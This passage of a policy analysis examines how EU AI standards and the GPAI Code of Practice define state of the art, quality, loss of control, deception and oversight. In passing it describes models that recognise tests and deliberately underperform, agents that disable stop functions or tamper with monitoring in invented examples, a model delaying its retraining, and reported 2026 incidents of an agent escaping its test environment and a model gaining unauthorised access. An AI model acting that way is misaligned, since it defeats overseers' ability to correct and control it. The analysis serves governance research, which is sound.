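There appear to be no reliable figures on how many manufacturers take the direct route. The Commission's 2021 proposal estimated verification costs of €3,000 to €7,500 for providers of high-risk AI systems, against an average system price of about €170,000. If that is roughly right, providers can afford verification, and their greater risk is probably that an authority will reject their argument after the product is on sale.

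Experience with medical devices suggests that companies rarely use this freedom to try unfamiliar methods. The EU's Medical Device Regulation began to apply in May 2021, but the Commission did not cite the European edition of ISO 14971 under it until May 2022. Manufacturers had good reason to follow the standard before then. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a set of answers to manufacturers, reported the Commission's view that recent editions of standards reflect the state of the art whether or not the Official Journal cites them.

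Applying that view to AI would help new techniques. If an international committee published a standard for AI checkers, a provider could cite it as evidence of the state of the art before anyone revised EN 18228.

### Three levels in German law

German law separates levels of technical progress that the AI Act groups under the single phrase "state of the art". The Federal Constitutional Court explained these levels in a 1978 case about the nuclear reactor at Kalkar. The last column applies them to the hiring example.

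| Level | What decides | Where German law uses it | Technique likely to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | The prevailing view among practitioners | Building law | Human review |
| State of the art (*Stand der Technik*) | Advanced methods that have proved suitable in practice, even if most practitioners don't yet accept them | Pollution control | Also the AI checker, if tests support it |
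| State of science and technology | The latest scientific knowledge, even if it demands more than engineers can yet do | Nuclear law | Possibly also the internal-feature test |

The German version of the AI Act refers to the *allgemein anerkannter Stand der Technik*, the "generally accepted state of the art", a phrase that combines the first two levels. Guide 2's original definition fits the middle level fairly well. The note adds general acceptance as good practice, which moves the definition towards the lowest level. A German assessor used to the middle level might therefore expect more from a provider than the note requires.

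EU law has no such scale. The Johner Institute says that no definitions of state of the art and state of science apply across all industries. Data protection law requires security measures that take account of "the state of the art", but does not use the words "generally acknowledged".

Product liability law comes closest to the highest German level. A manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that this knowledge includes the most advanced, as long as it was accessible, regardless of industry practice. A new directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, keeps this defence and explicitly covers software. An interpretability method that nobody in industry uses might therefore not count under the AI Act but still defeat a manufacturer's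 defence if it could have revealed a defect that later injured someone.

### Whether the note screens out weak methods or delays good ones

A committee has good reason to keep unproven methods out of safety arguments. According to The European Files, requirements for topics such as trustworthiness are hard to define because those topics are immature or lack scientific consensus. If a standard had required sparse autoencoders in 2024, providers might still be using them to detect harmful intent, even though a simpler probe does this better.

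The opposite danger is that a method never becomes accepted because providers wait for each other to adopt it. Suppose 100 providers could each use an AI checker for €10,000 a year. It would prevent errors worth €12,000 a year at 15 of them and €6,000 a year at each of the other 85. Compliance credit would be worth another €5,000 to each provider, but assessors grant it only after 30 providers have adopted the method. The 15 adopt it and the others wait, so the number never reaches 30. If assessors instead granted credit for evidence that the checker works, all 100 would adopt it, because each of the other 85 would gain €11,000, which is more than the cost.

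That outcome depends on assessors confusing general acceptance with general use. Security experts, for example, accept offline backups as good practice, although many companies don't keep them. The definition also refers to consolidated findings of science, so a provider could cite several independent studies of a method that few competitors use. But a cautious assessor will find it easier to ask what other companies do.

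The note seems reasonable for claims that rest on an unproven method alone, such as the claim that a model no longer represents age. It does more damage if assessors apply it to methods like the AI checker, which a provider can test on its own product. In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) argue that the standards must balance detail and legal clarity with flexibility for new technologies. It could help to add a sentence to the note saying that a method also counts if the provider has objective evidence of how well it works in the system concerned.

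The definition is unlikely to lock in any particular technique, because it refers to capability "at a given time" and what it covers changes with accepted practice. But the delay before a new method counts as state of the art could persist, and the committee can't remove it alone while the Commission's request contains the same restriction. EU law on industrial emissions defines "emerging techniques" separately from the best available ones and allows temporary exemptions for testing them. The Commission could add a similar category when it extends or replaces its expiring request.

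## The first cited European AI standard: who wrote it and how it can be changed

One European AI standard, EN 18286, already has legal effect. It sets out how a provider should organise its work to comply with the AI Act, including how staff test a system before release, control later changes and report serious incidents. A provider that follows it is now presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. To correct a definition, the committee therefore has to change a text that companies can already rely on in law.

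### From a failed vote to the Official Journal

The enquiry on the draft opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026). To pass, a draft normally needs approval from at least 55% of the national bodies that vote, representing at least 65% of the voting countries' population. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft missed both thresholds and drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed how to resolve them, and the committee set aside five days in London in March 2026 for people who wanted a decision reconsidered.

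The revised text of the quality management standard was approved in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October. The Commission can attach a restriction to a citation, as it did for connected devices that work without a password. The European Parliament confirms that the standard became harmonised in October and mentions no restriction.

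The formal stages, from the start of the enquiry to the citation, took 349 days, including the failed vote. Anyone who wants to change the text can treat this as a minimum. Providers of hiring or credit-scoring systems don't have to comply with Article 17 until 2 December 2027, so a correction before then would disrupt few of them. But an amendment that also took 349 days would have to enter its enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited by then.

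### Quality as compliance

ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, uses the vocabulary of ISO 9000, which defines quality as the "degree to which a set of inherent characteristics of an object fulfils requirements". The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), instead defines quality as a "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". According to a note in the draft, quality here means compliance with the AI Act and differs from ISO 9001's concept, which includes customers' expectations.

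Deleting the word "degree" also makes quality something a product either has or lacks. Suppose two hiring systems both meet the Act, but one wrongly rejects four in every 1,000 qualified applicants and the other only one. Under ISO 9000's definition, the second system has higher quality in this respect, whereas under the draft's definition we can say only that both have quality.

The committee also narrowed the definition of "requirement". ISO's management standards define a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". In the draft, it must be "stated and obligatory". Changing "or" to "and" excludes expectations that are stated but not binding. The source line records the removal of "generally implied" but not this change.

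Losing the implied expectations could matter for alignment. A company that buys an AI agent expects it not to deceive the employees who supervise it, but may not think to put that in the contract. ISO's wording can cover that expectation, while the draft's wording covers it only if the law or another binding text includes it.

There is still a good case for the narrower meaning of quality. The customer for hiring software is the employer, who might be satisfied with a system that discriminates. ISO 9001 also expects companies to obey the law, but the draft puts the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights directly into its first note on quality, which helps a rejected applicant more than a promise to satisfy the employer.

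The definition also has little content of its own, which makes it less of a problem. If the future robustness standard doesn't require a test of whether a system pursues the right goal, a provider's quality management can leave that out too. If a later edition adds such a test, the definition of quality will cover it without any change to EN 18286. The risk of definitional lock-in therefore lies mostly in the standards that specify the technical requirements.

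The draft gives "validation" a more demanding meaning. Verification confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation confirms that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. A test like CoinRun could count as validation because it can reveal that a benefits agent meets its specification by approving every complete file, even those of ineligible people. The committee took this definition from a vocabulary of measurement science and kept the original example, about measuring nitrogen in water and in human blood serum. According to a note, the term has no direct relation to the validation datasets used in machine learning.

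The scope of the published standard suggests that the committee kept the idea of quality as compliance after the 1,288 comments. The 2025 draft covered the definition, implementation, maintenance "and improvement" of a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) no longer includes improvement in its description of the published edition. The committee may have reworded the definition of quality, but it did not move the standard's purpose closer to ISO 9001's.

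### Who sits on the committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published *Bias Baked In*. The study classified 143 JTC 21 members by employer and found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies. The committee's own survey in spring 2025 seems to contradict this. According to the European Commission, the survey showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

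The survey is less conclusive than that summary implies. ETUC reports 146 responses from 195 eligible participants and warns that the sample may not be representative. If 74 respondents, the smallest possible majority, worked outside industry, the share among all eligible participants could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on how many of the 49 non-respondents worked in industry.

The two results may also differ because of how each study classified consultants. If, for example, the 146 respondents included 62 company employees, 16 self-employed consultants and 68 people from public bodies, universities and civil society, counting the consultants as business would give business a 53% majority, while counting them as independents would give the non-business group a 58% majority. In a later complaint to the European Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to ensure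 that consultants disclose their clients, which would help to classify them.

Outsiders can't easily check either result. The European Commission says the standards bodies' internal platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that person. A code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. Such rules can help people speak freely during negotiations, but they make it hard to tell whose interests a definition serves.

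A headcount doesn't measure influence either. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, chairs the working group on quality and risk management. The European consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC credits it with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental coalition ECOS mostly follows the work without joining the technical discussions.

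The EU subsidises all four organisations because taking part in long projects is expensive. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year and ANEC €1.37 million, which covers all their standards work, not just AI. A large technology company can easily pay for several full-time experts.

The European Commission considers it reasonable for industry to have a central role, since writing these standards takes technical expertise and companies are their main users. That is a fair reason to have many industry experts on the committee, but a weaker reason to keep their identities secret, because the rules also affect people who will never read a standard, such as applicants for jobs and loans.

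### Alignment researchers and the drafting groups

Peter Cihon, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019) that the leading AI laboratories were not taking part in AI standards work. He urged them to join because standards could spread good safety practices across companies and countries.

A few people from the field have joined since then. SaferAI, a French non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, has contributed to JTC 21's work on risk management. Koen Holtman, who has published research on corrigibility, has also taken part in the committee. The laboratories' involvement is harder to judge because participants' affiliations are not public. A laboratory that does take part may send a compliance specialist who has never worked on alignment.

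The committee could use more researchers. In late 2025, Commission representatives attributed much of the delay to a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC. But the work suits researchers badly because a committee may spend months on a paragraph and won't list them as authors, whereas they can post their own paper within days of finishing it.

CEN and CENELEC's response to the delay favoured people who were already involved. In October 2025, they asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. The aim was to make the standards available by the end of 2026, but most will miss that date.

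A small group can probably write more consistent definitions than a large one, because the same people can compare all six drafts. More consistency was needed, since the European Commission had reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found problems with how the standards fitted together. The disadvantage is that members outside the group see a definition only after its authors have built requirements around it.

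The draft of EN 18286 failed its enquiry, so the committee had to go through all the comments before publication. If a few more countries had voted yes, and the rule that lets late drafts skip the formal vote had applied, the committee could have left those comments for the second edition. Under that rule, a national body that supports a draft has a reason to vote no if it considers one of the definitions harmful.

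### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. After receiving a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, she opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability in AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*). In a letter of 26 September 2025, she asked the Commission detailed questions and asked to inspect documents (Anjinho, 2025).

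The dispute depends on when a standard becomes law. The complainant argued that if harmonised standards are law, the people who write them should follow the same principles of openness as other lawmakers. The complainant relied on *James Elliott*, the judgment that made harmonised standards part of EU law, and on *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), in which the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to such standards.

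The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It argued that the judgment on access therefore doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The public can still comment during the enquiry. But on the Commission's reading, people would have a right to see a definition only once it has legal effect, and the committee's discussion of why it chose that definition would stay closed even then.

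The Commission's position fits the wording of the judgments reasonably well, but it doesn't answer the practical complaint. A researcher who wants to correct a definition needs to know about it while the committee is still choosing between alternatives, and needs to know who is arguing for each one.

On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to act, although EU institutions often accept such requests. Most of the AI standards are still in development, so any change could affect them before they are published.

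### Five ways to change a definition

A citation in the Official Journal refers to a particular edition, in this case EN 18286:2026. If the committee corrects a definition, following the corrected version gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites the new text. The Commission often keeps the old citation valid for a transition period so that companies can adapt, and during that time a provider can use either the old or the new definition.

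| Route | Who starts it | Past use |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review | The standards bodies, normally within five years of publication | The medical risk standard ISO 14971 gained its definition of state of the art in 2019, 12 years after the previous edition |
| Amendment | The committee, at any time | The European edition of ISO 14971 gained annexes on the new medical device law in 2021, two years after publication |
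| Formal objection | A member state or the European Parliament | In 2015 the Commission restricted the citation of a standard for earth-moving machines because of its rules on the driver's view |
| Withdrawal of the citation | The Commission, after an objection | A standard for devices that catch falling workers lost its citation in 2010, and a new edition followed in 2014 |
| Common specifications | The Commission | Rules for products such as coloured contact lenses arrived in December 2022, about two and a half years after their original deadline |

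A periodic review only determines whether a standard is confirmed, revised or withdrawn, and any revision then takes more time. The Commission says standards take six years to develop on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). If the committee waited until 2031 to review EN 18286 and then took that long to revise it, the second edition would appear in 2037. Amending a single definition should be much quicker, and the committee can start an amendment without waiting for a review.

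A formal objection can be powerful because it doesn't depend on the committee's agreement. The European Commission can respond by keeping the citation, restricting it or withdrawing it. Restriction is more precise than withdrawal because it can remove the presumption of conformity from one clause and leave the rest of the standard in force. Changes to the lists of cited standards are common. The European Commission records five amendments between 12 September and 30 October 2024, although many such changes only replace one edition with another.

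However, an objector has to show that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover, not just that researchers have a better definition. In the earth-moving case, the law required that drivers be able to see people near the machine, so an objector could point to a specific danger that remained under the standard. The AI Act requires only an "appropriate level" of robustness. A member state could argue that a level can't be appropriate if the system may pursue the wrong goal, but the Commission could reasonably disagree. The Act's vagueness lets the committee choose a good definition, but it also makes a poor one harder to challenge.

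Common specifications let the Commission write the technical rules itself. Under the Act's 2024 text, it can do so when the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard or deliver an inadequate one, but not while a cited standard covers the requirement. To replace a definition in EN 18286 this way, it would first have to withdraw the standard's citation. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. The contact lens example suggests that the Commission may be no faster than a committee.

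### Whether repair is likely enough

Defenders of the system argue that even an imperfect shared definition is worth having. If every provider chose its own meaning of robustness, assessors would have to argue about the definition before looking at test results, and customers couldn't compare products. Small companies would suffer most, because they can't afford a lawyer to defend an unusual definition. Errors are also easier to find and correct in one shared definition than in many separate ones.

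EN 18286 supports much of this argument. The Commission and national bodies did not simply approve whatever industry or the drafters proposed. The Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001 as a poor fit for the Act. National bodies then rejected the first draft of the European replacement, and the committee revised it within months.

All of those corrections came before the citation, though, when nobody had built a compliance file around the text. They also concerned whether a standard fit the Act, which the Commission and the national bodies have a duty to check, while nobody has a duty to compare a standard with alignment research. If a definition of robustness satisfies the Act but doesn't cover whether a system pursues the right goal, a committee member has to notice the omission and persuade the others to spend time on it.

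The European Commission's checks could make that harder. The Commission says its checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests that show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. A test that times a stop function easily meets this condition, but most tests of a model's goals don't yet. Alignment researchers will therefore probably have to supply a reproducible test along with a better definition.

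The same checklist tells committees to avoid interpreting legal requirements. This advice seems hard for a committee to follow when it defines robustness or transparency, because the Act doesn't define either term. A committee that takes the advice seriously may choose a vague definition, so that the tests determine what counts as robust or transparent.

The Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation in October 2026 that could make standards faster to correct. EUbusiness reports that it would set clearer deadlines and cut the average development time from six years to four. It would also let interim documents support conformity while a full standard is in progress and, under certain conditions, allow greater use of technical specifications from outside the official standards bodies. A well-tested method for measuring whether agents resist shutdown might then gain legal recognition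 before a complete European standard exists. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, so the first editions of most AI standards will probably appear under the current rules.

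## The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Few alignment researchers sit on the standards committees, but AI safety researchers helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, another compliance text under the AI Act. The Code appeared on 10 July 2025 and applies to models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The Code's definitions are much closer to research usage than those in the draft standards.

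### What the Code covers and what signing it does

The chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the European Commission appointed independent AI experts to lead the drafting of that chapter. They included Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now works on AI safety.

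Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must meet its transparency and copyright duties by other means. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* notes that Meta and the Chinese developers have not signed.

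The Code has less legal force than a cited standard. The European Commission considers it an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can therefore find that a company followed the Code and still broke the law.

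Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

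The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. The Code's definitions may therefore affect companies that never signed it.

### Loss of control as a codified term

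Providers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

This is close to the opposite of corrigibility. The Code lists misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification among the possible causes, whereas the examples in the international specification on controllability are breakdowns such as lost communication. The word "reliably" also makes the definition demanding. If an agent halts in 97 of 100 trials and disables the stop function in the other three, its developers can usually shut it down, but not reliably.

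Researchers often use the term for something more extreme. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and experts disagree widely about how likely these are, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The Code's definition applies earlier, when people can no longer rely on their controls. However, it probably doesn't cover a hospital that could switch off a model but depends on it too much to risk doing so.

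The Code separates a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). The ten propensities it lists as possible sources of risk include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems. Article 15 of the Act does not make clear whether a wrong goal counts as an error, but a benefits agent that has learned to approve every complete file plainly fits the Code's category of misalignment with human intent. The chapter would apply to that agent only if the underlying model posed a systemic risk.

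The glossary does not define misalignment, but each provider must give the AI Office a specification of how it intends its model to behave. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. An assessor can compare the model's behaviour with this document. However, the provider writes the specification, so a model could follow it perfectly even if it is a bad one. The entry on human values gives little help beyond mentioning fundamental rights.

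The list also includes "harmful resistance to goal modification". Alignment researchers would object to the word "harmful", because a corrigible system doesn't resist correction at all. If a model delayed its own retraining by an hour to finish a report, the provider could call the resistance harmless. The provider would have a weaker case under the definition of loss of control, which leaves out "harmful".

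For loss of control, providers must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and may also include propensities. Suppose two models can both disable their monitoring in 30% of attempts when testers ask them to, but only one ever does so unasked, in 2% of ordinary tasks. A provider that uses only capabilities would put both in the same tier. Treating them alike is a sensible precaution, because a model can hide a tendency more easily than testers can rule it out.

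The better-behaved model counts in its provider's favour later, when the provider has to justify the remaining risk. The Code's examples of safety mitigations include changing a model's behaviour through training. Anthropic's training of Claude not to undermine human oversight fits this category, though it has no obvious place in an Article 14 file.

### Deception, evaluations and mitigations

The Code defines deception as model behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", and explicitly includes a model that notices a test and deliberately performs badly. Researchers usually add that the false beliefs must serve some purpose. Without that condition, a chatbot that always gives the wrong deadline for a tax return counts as deceiving its users, even if it has only learned the wrong date. The Code's broader definition is easier to apply in practice, because an assessor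 doesn't have to prove what the model was trying to achieve.

The Code defines "model evaluation" only as a technique for assessing systemic risk and sets out the detailed requirements in an appendix. Evaluations must be reproducible and free of methodological flaws, and their results must be a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Providers must also use techniques that minimise the risk of deception during testing. Evaluation teams should have suitable access to the model, which can include its internal activations and written reasoning, and the Code lists at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. These rules address the problem of models recognising tests much more directly than ISO/IEC's draft on robustness does.

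The Code requires safety mitigations to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum requirement, so robustness to attack is compulsory, while the eight mitigations listed afterwards are only examples. "Robust" here describes the safeguard, not the model's performance. For example, a filter isn't robust in this sense if it blocks a request for a weapon design but lets through the same request written in verse.

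One of the examples is a defence against "a model's ability to subvert its other safety mitigations". Researchers call this kind of work AI control, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if it tries to get around its safeguards.

### Credit for new methods

The draft standard on risk management uses "state of the art" to mean generally accepted good practice. The Code calls roughly the same thing "best practice", which it defines by what providers of the most advanced models accept. It reserves "state of the art" for the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A company that sells both a general-purpose model and a hiring system would have to use "state of the art" in different senses in its two compliance files.

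The Code requires evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates to be "at least state-of-the-art". A new method can therefore become one that providers are expected to use, rather than one that only earns them credit.

Under one of the Code's recitals, which are introductory statements that guide how to read it, a provider's innovation should count as advancing the state of the art if the provider can demonstrate equal or better safety through alternative, more efficient means. Such an innovation also merits consideration for wider adoption. The recital creates no commitment by itself, but the glossary supports it by allowing "appropriate" measures to go beyond the state of the art. A provider that relies on such a method must keep a justification for the AI Office.

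Consider how this would apply to the experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features related to recognising tests. Suppose a provider wants to know how often its agent tampers with monitoring, and gets these invented results:

| Test | Working days to prepare | Tampering per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 2 | 2 |
| Highly realistic test | 40 | 28 |
| Ordinary test, test-recognition features suppressed | 4 | 30 |
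| Ordinary test, random features suppressed | 4 | 3 |

Suppressing features could damage a model and make it behave erratically, but suppressing random features (the last row) made almost no difference, so damage alone probably doesn't explain the 30 cases. The provider can argue that its method finds about as much tampering as the realistic test in a tenth of the time, which is the kind of comparison the recital calls for. The AI Office could still ask whether both tests found the same kinds of tampering.

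The Code's evaluation rules already allow testers to fine-tune a model to reveal hidden behaviour, and its definition of the state of the art covers methods from the forefront of research. Under the draft risk management standard, an assessor could object that the altered model isn't the product on sale and that the method is experimental, but neither objection works well under the Code.

A provider that uses the method finds fifteen times as much misbehaviour as it would with the ordinary test, and may have to fix it before release. Its main reason to use the method anyway is that ignoring a known defence against deception could breach the Code.

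This approach has the opposite risk to that of the draft standard. Nobody certifies when a research result has become the state of the art, and the newest method may be worse than a simple one, as sparse autoencoders were at detecting harmful intent. A provider that kept using the simpler method would have a defence, because "appropriate" also means suitable for the purpose.

### How "risk oversight" gets its meaning

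Commitment 8 of the Code requires providers to assign responsibility for "systemic risk oversight", which it describes as overseeing the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk. This description explains little, because it defines oversight as overseeing. The term concerns how a company supervises its own staff, not how a caseworker checks an AI system's decisions.

The European Commission's October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), applies the usual methods of legal interpretation to such phrases. These methods draw on the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule.

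Suppose a company's head of research also claims the role of risk oversight. The methods might give these results:

- **Ordinary meaning:** she may qualify, because she does oversee the processes.
- **Surrounding text:** she probably doesn't. The Code gives heads of research as an example of people who own a risk, and its model arrangement assigns oversight to a board committee or an independent body.
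- **Purpose:** she doesn't, because she would be checking her own decisions.

The report also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities. Companies may follow such a checklist even if no one amends the Code.

Other terms are developing in a similar way. In *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the European Commission's AI Office published the results of a workshop on what makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent. The Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the taskforce has discussed how to forecast future capabilities and identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. This process is faster than revising a standard, but it regularly involves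 the companies that must follow the terms in discussing what those terms mean.

If a dispute reaches court, judges may prefer yet another meaning. Maas (2023), in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, warns that courts in many jurisdictions give legal terms their ordinary meaning, which can differ from how experts use them. The Code's request to be interpreted in light of its purpose, controlling systemic risk, is meant to reduce this problem.

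### The boundary between a model and a system

The Safety and Security chapter applies to models, while the Act's high-risk requirements apply to AI systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent boundary between the two. Most official definitions derive from the OECD's work, and the OECD's revisions made the ambiguity worse.

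One proposal for today's neural networks is that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

A recruitment company might build an agent on another company's general-purpose model and find that the agent sends rejection letters before a recruiter has approved them. If the recruitment company gave the agent careless instructions, the fault lies in the system, and the company must correct it under the high-risk rules once they apply. If the model tends to act without approval whatever instructions it is given, the problem also concerns the model's developer. The supervisor may also differ. The AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities are responsible for many of the systems that other companies build on them, according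 to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

Courts and regulators already face such questions. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the app's developers rather than the developer of the underlying model because they had added components that drew out the obscene responses. Italy's data protection authority faced a problem with the model itself when it banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used in training. It lifted the ban after OpenAI made new disclosures, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

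The Code uses "model" more broadly than Sun and colleagues propose. The term includes versions with different tools and safeguards, and providers must consider the software around the model where they can foresee it. A filter outside the trained parameters therefore counts as one of the model provider's safety mitigations. Under the narrower definition, the provider could argue that whoever built the system was responsible for the filter. The broader meaning seems better for safety, because the model's developer usually knows most about its weaknesses. But it leaves some doubt about who is responsible if a customer turns the filter off.

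### Is the Code too vague, or too close to company practice?

Many of the Code's requirements depend on the word "appropriate", and providers set their own risk tiers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. That will take staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

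Some of the Code's rules are specific. A provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and must supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. But precise rules can become outdated. Maas gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed. Officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade.

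Two incidents in summer 2026 led to the first serious test of enforcement. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office demanded more information after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Uuk, the Commission was also asking in November about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

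Broad wording has thus been enough to support questions, but nobody knows whether it can support a fine. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. One difficulty may be that the OpenAI agent was still in testing, whereas the Act mainly regulates models on the market. The Code explicitly covers development before release, but any fine would have to be based on the Act.

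The other common criticism is that the Code turns the leading companies' habits into rules. Its definition of best practice supports this criticism because it counts only those companies' acceptance, and so does its treatment of older models. A model on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a "safe reference model" without a full assessment, provided its developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The developer can then skip independent evaluation of a new model that is no more capable than the reference model and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk.

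The Code still goes beyond industry practice in several places. It generally requires independent evaluation of more capable models and gives outside researchers access to versions with the fewest safeguards. Meta refused to sign partly because it thought the Code went far beyond the Act, which suggests that the Code does more than summarize what companies already do.

The criticism is strongest for the level of acceptable risk. A provider must justify its limit for loss-of-control risk, but the Code sets no number that the limit must meet. The draft risk management standard has the same weakness.

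### If a harmonised standard replaces the Code

Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. Complying with a cited standard would then give them a presumption of conformity, which the Code cannot give.

Article 40 of the AI Act provides for standards on general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). But the standards now in development cover only high-risk systems, and the Commission does not appear to have requested any for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

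The change could weaken some definitions. Under the Code, providers may be obliged to suppress test-recognition features. If the committee again defined the state of the art as accepted good practice, an assessor could ignore that method. The Commission could prevent this by putting the Code's definition into its standardisation request, as it prescribed the narrower meaning for high-risk systems. The concept of misalignment with human intent would be harder to keep, because the Commission wants harmonised standards to contain reproducible tests.

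International definitions could influence providers sooner, since the Code allows signatories to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. A provider might cite the ISO/IEC specification on controllability as evidence that people can shut its model down. That would support only part of the provider's case, because the specification doesn't address whether the model has an incentive to resist shutdown.

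## NIST's vocabulary in American law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and following a standard there creates no general presumption that a company's AI is lawful. But a state legislature can give a voluntary document legal weight by protecting companies that follow it. Texas and Colorado both passed laws that do this with documents from NIST, the standards agency.

### The framework and its definitions

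The main document is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress called for in a 2020 law. It lists 72 desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. One is that an organisation has people and procedures ready to deactivate a system whose results don't fit its intended use.

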